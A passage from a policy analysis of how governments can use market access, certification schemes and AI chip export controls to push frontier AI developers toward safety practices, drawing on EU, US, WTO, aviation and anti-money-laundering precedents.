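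DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's data protection regulator within a few months of contesting another regulator's authority. It suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and restored them in April, after it had revised its privacy policy for Korean users and let them refuse the use of their prompts for training. The Korean regulator gave DeepSeek a clear way to return to the market, as the Garante had done for ChatGPT.

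None of these cases shows whether a developer would change how it evaluates or secures a model. Checking a safety evaluation requires access to the model and people who understand the test, whereas a regulator can read a privacy notice from outside the company.

### Products that companies held back from Europe

Companies sometimes choose to withhold products while they work out what the law requires. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, nearly four months after its first release, and added privacy information and controls after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld some models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on iPhones in the EU until 2025 because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

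These delays show that *L* applies in both directions, since Europeans went without the products and the companies went without the sales. Companies can also use the delays to lobby, because blaming the regulator puts pressure on it. The reason for a delay is often uncertain. Meta's personal agent, Muse, was available in the United States and Canada before it reached the EU in December 2026, as Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced. A gap like that could come from translation or commercial priorities as well as from law.

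The frontier developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still sell their models in the EU and have signed the code, which suggests that complying costs them less than the market is worth. It may also mean that the duties require little beyond what these developers would have done anyway.

### American pressure on EU rules

The US government has treated Europe's digital rules as barriers to trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on American chip exports if he considered their digital taxes or regulations unfair to American companies. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation. MLex reported that the administration also accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign the code of practice.

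The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI, but American pressure was only one possible reason. European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that businesses needed to comply were late. The rules for frontier models, which apply mostly to American companies, took effect on time. Pressure seems more likely to influence what the Commission does next. If the Commission removed a leading American model from the market, the EU would lose the model and risk tariffs on cars or medicines, so officials may prefer a binding promise or a modest fine.

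American policy could also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and according to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely. Until the US and the EU agree on a common standard, each can call the other's rules protectionist, as developing countries have long done with labour conditions on trade.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

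In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed that governments share the burden of enforcement through an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators met them. National regulators, rather than the organisation, would normally inspect developers, which should reassure states that fear foreign inspectors might copy their companies' secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. The scheme would not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

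Certified countries would outlaw imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those countries. After a transition period, a country might have to enforce these restrictions to keep its certificate.

That last rule addresses the problem that weakened the ILO's calls for action against Myanmar, where each government could leave sanctions to the others. Suppose a certified country sells $30 billion a year of AI-dependent goods to other certified countries and $5 billion to an uncertified neighbour. Without the rule, it would gain by trading with both, but with the rule it would risk $30 billion in sales to keep $5 billion, so it would enforce the ban. Members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the ban, whereas the usual difficulty is getting governments to coordinate to enforce one.

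The calculation changes if a large economy stays outside the scheme. If the same country sold $50 billion to an uncertified United States, it would give up its certificate instead. Members would also be cutting themselves off from the technology they wanted to make safe, because the United States makes many of the leading models and designs most of the chips. The scheme could therefore put strong pressure on small and medium-sized countries, but it could start to affect most frontier developers only if the United States or China joined. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of states and expanding, which would work best if the group included one of those two.

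Tracing goods made with uncertified models would be harder still. Customs officials already struggle to tell whether a solar panel contains silicon from Xinjiang, even though silicon leaves physical traces and invoices. If an engineer used an uncertified model to write a few lines of a car's software, nothing in the car would show it. Members could refuse the models themselves much more easily, since only a few companies sell the most capable ones. But that narrower rule would leave companies in uncertified countries free to use dangerous models and export what they made with them.

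### Money-laundering lists and aviation audits

Trager and colleagues take part of their design from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. Its members assess one another, and it publishes a grey list of countries with serious weaknesses and a blacklist of the worst. Grey-listing does not require any country to impose sanctions, but banks may check payments involving a grey-listed country more closely or stop doing business there.

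*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that capital inflows to developing and emerging economies fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after they were put on the grey list. Some of that fall may have other causes, since countries with weak banks and courts may lose investment anyway. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

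As with labour standards, law improved more than practice. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to investigate and prosecute money laundering. Powerful countries have also faced less risk of being listed. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on a list.

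Aviation offers better evidence that certification can change how a regulator works. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, but the United States and the EU impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country's regulator meets the UN agency's standards. If the regulator does not, the country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. This limits disruption for passengers and gives the airlines a reason to press their government.

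The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014 and restored it in April 2015, after India had moved to hire 75 more full-time inspectors. It downgraded Mexico's in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law and American experts helped its regulator. The link between the penalty and the reform is unusually direct because the FAA told each government what to fix, though two cases do not show that flying became safer.

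Aviation also shows that a leading regulator can certify an unsafe product. The FAA had one of the best reputations of any regulator when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Other countries had accepted the FAA's approval, and many grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The countries that host frontier AI developers would probably also have the most respected AI regulators, so other governments would have the least reason to check the approvals in which a mistake could do the most harm.

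Both systems also began with more agreement than there is about AI safety. Aviation authorities can compare accident rates over millions of flights. For AI, Trager and colleagues accept that certification must wait for consensus on minimum standards.

### Would WTO rules allow it?

A ban on goods from uncertified countries would conflict with basic WTO rules, which forbid most import and export bans and require members to treat one another's goods equally. A country defending the ban would need an exception, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception does not cover measures that discriminate arbitrarily or are disguised restrictions on trade.

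The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it had demanded essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. The United States then accepted other programmes if they were comparably effective, and offered to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

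A certification scheme would therefore be easiest to defend if it accepted different kinds of regulation with similar results, let any country apply, and began with genuine negotiations. The hardest part to defend would be the ban on goods that embody uncertified AI. A government would have to show, for example, why it needed to exclude a chair because its designer had used a foreign chatbot. A ban on selling the dangerous model itself is much more closely connected to safety.

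Most developers sell access to their models online, which WTO members would probably treat as trade in services. Services fall under a separate agreement with similar exceptions, and each country's obligations under it depend partly on which sectors it promised to open.

Governments could instead invoke national security. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims and that some were valid only during a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States denies that panels can review its security decisions. Enforcement is also weak, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to it. WTO law would therefore affect how governments justified a scheme more than whether they could start one.

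### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use market access to punish a developer for keeping a safety limit. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

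The government argues that a supplier that can influence its model after delivery could interfere with military operations. It can also argue that elected officials and the courts, rather than a company, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Anthropic replied that the government was retaliating against it for stating its views. A company that refuses a contract term normally just loses the contract, but the designation marks Anthropic as a danger to other buyers.

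The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

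In the inequality, the designation adds the loss of government business to *c*, the cost of keeping a safety practice. Competitors without such limits avoid this loss, so the designation pushes developers to weaken theirs. The EU's procedure is harder to use this way, because the Commission must point to a duty in the Act and hear the developer before fining it. The Pentagon relied on national-security powers, where American courts tend to defer to the government. A developer that sells to both could be fined in the EU for having too few safeguards and also lose US government contracts for insisting on one.

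## Conditions on access to AI chips and computing power

The EU and the Pentagon deal with developers that already have a model to sell. A government that controls the supply of chips can set its terms before a developer trains the model. The United States has done this since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. It has used its control mainly to keep computing power away from rivals, and hardly at all to change how anyone tests or secures an AI model.

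### Why chips can be controlled

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Almost every step uses American technology, so the United States claims legal authority over many chips that never enter the country.

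Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public information, describes leading sites that have over 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Trager and colleagues suggested going further, with a registry that would record the owner of every specialised AI chip under a unique number.

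But counting chips does not show what they compute. From outside the building, a chip testing a model for dangerous abilities looks much like one training a dangerous model. Control over chips can bring *p*, the chance of detection in the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, close to one for a rule about who owns chips. For a rule about safety practices, *p* may be no higher than under California's reporting law.

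### An export licence, step by step

Since January 2026, American companies have had a realistic chance of getting a licence to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip. Before then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, presumed it would refuse such licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the procedure.

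1. **Application.** The exporter names the buyer and gives the chip's specifications. Its processing power and memory speed must be below fixed limits.
2. **American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any US order. It may send China and Macau no more than half as much of the product, measured by processing power, as it has shipped to US customers.
3. **Users.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It also explains how the buyer screens its own customers, and lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
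4. **Model weights.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.
5. **Site security.** The exporter describes how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
6. **Laboratory check.** An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said.
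7. **Decision.** BIS and other agencies approve or refuse each application on its merits.

BIS can suspend or revoke a licence, and can fine or prosecute companies that break its terms. Revoking a licence stops future shipments, but the buyer keeps the chips that have already arrived.

The threat is therefore stronger if the chips arrive in stages. Suppose a data-centre company wants 100,000 chips, each worth $10,000 in profit, and a safety practice would cost it $100 million. If all the chips arrive at once, the company has little to lose afterwards by dropping the practice. If they arrive in four equal batches, it still has $750 million at stake after the first, and keeping the practice pays if the chance of detection and punishment, *p* × *q*, is above about 13%. After the third batch, only $250 million is at stake, and *p* × *q* must exceed 40%. The United States could keep some leverage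 after the last batch if the company also wanted the next generation of chips, as Cambodia's factories wanted the next year's quota.

### From the diffusion rule to the rules of late 2026

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system known as the diffusion rule. About 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them at all, and most other countries faced national limits. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

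Those mitigations mostly concerned the security of data centres. The rule built on an October 2024 scheme under which BIS approved foreign data centres in advance. *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that the centres had to meet physical and cyber security standards before exporters could ship to them without a separate licence each time. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the diffusion rule added controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, and security duties that approved centres would have had to meet from January 2026.

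Chip companies and several US allies had objected to the rule's limits. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore offers no evidence about whether trading access to chips for compliance with standards would work worldwide.

The administration bargained with individual governments and companies instead. It agreed a technology partnership with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. That November it let G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and BIS issued the licensing procedure a month later.

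A July 2026 rule allows UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to buy advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The newest rule covers computing power rented remotely. A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still use them over the internet in a data centre abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever those companies operate (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). That requirement did not cover data centres owned by anyone else. Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides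 a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US rules use for chips. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a job across linked buildings.

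| Rule | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Advance approval of data centres, October 2024 | Physical and cyber security; assurances from the host government |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | National limits; security standards for larger purchases; controls on model weights |
| H200-class sales to China, January 2026 | Enough supply for US buyers; no military use; customer checks; site security |
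| UAE, July 2026 | Buyer must be a government agency or an approved company |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

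### Security conditions without safety tests

None of these rules requires anyone to test whether an AI model is dangerous. The laboratory in the January procedure tests only chips. The conditions on model weights restrict who may have a model, but not what it can do or how carefully its developer examined it. Protecting weights does help safety by making it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. Wang and colleagues found that companies showed less evidence of keeping the White House commitment on this than of keeping any other, so an outside requirement could be useful. But a model trained in a perfectly guarded data centre can still help people make biological weapons.

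BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so one of them may contain a safety term unknown to outsiders. The list of companies approved for the UAE suggests that safety was not a criterion. It includes xAI, which came seventh of nine in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and leaves out Anthropic, which came first, though Anthropic may not have asked to be on it. For companies that do ask, BIS will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of complying with export rules, according to the Federal Register.

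The US government also wants other things from the same licences, including supplies for American customers, a share of the revenue and a lead over China. Any safety term would have to compete with these aims, as labour conditions compete with tariffs in the USMCA talks.

### What G42, the Gulf states and Malaysia changed

The Emirati company G42 is the clearest case of a company that changed its conduct to get American chips. It had used equipment from Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to much of the Middle East. That December, G42's chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both sides, and by February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42,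 under an agreement that gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

The promised reward, the demand and the change came in quick succession, and G42's chief executive gave the American relationship as his reason. The change was also well suited to this sort of pressure, because replacing servers costs money but does not slow a company's research, and an inspector can see whether a Huawei server is still in the rack. The chips were only part of what G42 received, since it also gained a large investor.

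There is one hint of an effect on safety practices. Microsoft said the agreement also covered the responsible development of AI, and a month later G42 signed the commitments developers made at the Seoul summit. In February 2025, it published the safety framework it had promised. However, most signatories did not need an export licence for their chips, and the two governments have not published the text of the assurances. G42 may have signed to be accepted as a frontier developer, or because Microsoft encouraged it to.

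The current terms for G42 are about ownership. Its approval and Core42's expire on 6 April 2027, and both must apply again unless they have become American companies by then. The UAE government has built up its own export controls and lets an American export-control officer work in the country. But the July rule also cites the UAE's help in a recent US military operation and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. A government with less to offer might not get the same treatment for the same security measures.

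Malaysia had a less encouraging experience. In July 2025 it began to require a permit and at least 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. It announced this shortly after the press reported that the United States planned to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Sixteen months later, Malaysia was on the list of countries that need a licence anyway. American officials may have judged that Malaysia did not enforce its permits well, or that permits could not deal with chips that stayed in the country while Chinese companies rented them. In either case, another government considering a similar law now has less reason to expect a reward. Malaysia's loss is only partial, since the new requirement, as Morrison Foerster notes, exempts US-headquartered buyers if the exporter files reports.

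These cases show that conditions on access to chips can change a buyer's suppliers, security and ownership, and its government's trade law. All of these changes can be checked by looking at a building, a share register or a statute. None of the cases tested whether a developer would delay a release or run a costly evaluation to keep its supply.

### Proposals to add safety conditions

**Customer checks by cloud providers** would require the smallest change to existing rules. Banks already have to identify their customers, and the January licence requires a similar check on remote users of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use the compute they have. A provider could also ask each large customer whether it is training a frontier model, and require a published safety framework before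 renting out more than a set amount of compute. The provider sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which may reveal a large training run. It normally cannot see whether the customer tested the model properly, and it loses business if it asks more questions than its rivals.

Location verification would show whether a chip is still where the licence says it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such a system a condition of export. The system would make diversion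 easier to detect, but it would not show what model the chip is training.

**Conditions built into the chip** could go further. A chip might need a new digital licence every few months, and slow down or stop without one. The exporting government could then withdraw access even after the chip was delivered. A more ambitious design would limit how many chips can work together, or record enough about a training run for an inspector to confirm its size later. Nvidia has rejected "kill switches", arguing that hackers or hostile governments could use them. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its chips, which Nvidia denied. Buyers who fear that their chips will be switched off for political reasons have more reason to support another supplier, so a stronger control may lose its effect sooner.

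*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes **supplying chips in exchange for safety commitments**. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The states that control the chip supply would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them, and deny chips to those that might undermine the arrangement. The proposal resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. A country that builds no frontier models could join easily and get chips for promises that require it to change little. The most important promises would have to come from the United States, which is also the country making the offer.

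Some recent proposals use compute to verify a treaty rather than to reward good behaviour. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move any group of more than 16 H100-class chips into monitored sites. Sixteen such chips would need about five years for a run of that size, so a group small enough to stay outside the monitored sites could not easily break the limit.

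*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes letting companies keep their chips but limiting the share of compute they use to make models more capable. Each company would log every job, including the chip-hours used, the type of work and the person or customer who ran it. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. In the paper's example, the share of compute used for research into new capabilities falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, and about half of all compute serves customers.

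Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. For a company with compute equal to a million H100s, that is 60,000 chips, still enough for a great deal of hidden research. The method could confirm that a company had slowed down substantially, but not that it had stopped.

Anthropic already publishes a little of this information. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company divides its compute and said the company planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic reports this voluntarily and can stop at any time, but its reporting shows that the records exist.

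### Chinese chips as a substitute

A buyer that can get equivalent chips elsewhere has little to lose, and the only serious alternative to American designs comes from China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output is equal to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts, and with Chinese-made memory alone its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

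Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimated its power supply from satellite images of the cooling equipment on its roofs, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. According to their *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), the working buildings hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

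Chinese developers can still do useful work with these chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that the system already handles large-scale user traffic. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because each request needs only a small group of chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

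Buyers outside China have fewer alternatives to American chips. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A Gulf or South-East Asian company that lost its American supply in 2026 would therefore struggle to replace it. So *L* is largest for countries that train few frontier models, and smaller for China, which trains several and has been preparing for years to do without American chips.

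Refusing chips to China also gives it no conditions to meet. The United States has never told Chinese developers that they could have better chips if they tested their models for dangerous abilities. Such a ban slows its target but, unlike the bonus for Cambodia or the order against Top Glove, does not reward any particular conduct. The January procedure for H200s would suit an offer of chips in exchange for testing, because it already requires a list of promises and a case-by-case decision. Chinese officials might refuse the offer as interference, and American critics of H200 sales would object to trading a military advantage for promises that are hard to check.

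### Models that need less compute

The assumption behind compute-based rules, that dangerous models need a lot of compute, has weakened. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the company used.

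An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. The number of chips needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in *d* days is then

**N = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × d)**

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For a 90-day run, *N* is about 32,000. The Horinger site, with the equivalent of 81,000 chips, could finish in about five weeks. If Huawei's less mature software halved the speed, it would take ten. A Chinese developer with Anthropic's methods could therefore train a model on this scale at a single Chinese data centre, without any American chips.

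It would still need those methods, and finding them takes compute too. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a design, and then need chips to serve their customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Access to chips can therefore remain valuable, and the threat of losing it strong, even when the size of a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

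The greater damage is to thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the diffusion rule used the same figure for its controls on model weights. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below that threshold, although the company would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would probably still cover them. Legislators can lower a threshold, but they would have to keep doing so. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed in the example drops from 32,000 to about 3,600 after two years. A regulator would then have to watch several times as many sites, many of them belonging to universities and ordinary companies.

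*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more. The reply is fair, but a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would still miss some models that advanced the frontier, because Kaplan includes some among those below it. The remote-access rule is less exposed to this problem, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years at its limit of about 760 H100s. The limit could therefore still constrain training after a good deal of progress in algorithms.

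Developers have begun to discuss limits that do not depend on chips. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss falls when a company uses more chips or better algorithms, so it would reflect algorithmic progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Outsiders also cannot determine it from satellite images, so companies would have to report it or let an inspector measure it.

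### Developers in the exporting country

An export licence applies when a chip, or control of it, crosses a border. Most of the leading developers are American and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the companies whose safety practices matter most buy their chips at home without a licence. A US rule that made exports depend on model testing could apply to a data centre in Abu Dhabi but not to OpenAI's main sites in Texas.

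Export rules could at least cover American developers when they build abroad, but the current rules exempt them. The July rule gives Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and five others unrestricted access to chips in the UAE, and the November rule exempts US-headquartered buyers in the five countries it added. BIS trusts these companies not to pass chips to China, but that doesn't show whether they test their models well.

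A government would need a domestic licensing system to impose conditions on its own developers. The United States came closest with an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. The order did not set conditions on using the chips, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A domestic licence could apply to large data centres instead of individual training runs. The operator would have to keep the kind of logs Dean and Larsen describe, admit inspectors, and refuse to train or run frontier models for a developer that had not met agreed safety standards. The licence would remain enforceable after the chips arrived, because a government can order a site on its own territory to stop work. It would also apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU's rules on selling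 a model may not cover. The regulator could also suspend part of a site's capacity for a few weeks instead of banning a product.

There are serious objections to licensing. A licence could favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and a government could use it to punish a developer it disliked, as Anthropic accuses the Pentagon of doing. To limit that danger, a licensing agency would need published standards, reasons for each decision and quick appeals. It would also need to know which safety tests to require, and no government has yet agreed on a list.

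Developers would probably threaten to move abroad. That threat is weaker for AI than for clothing, because a developer that left the United States would need an export licence to take its chips with it or buy new ones. The US government could attach the same safety conditions to the export licence as to the domestic one.
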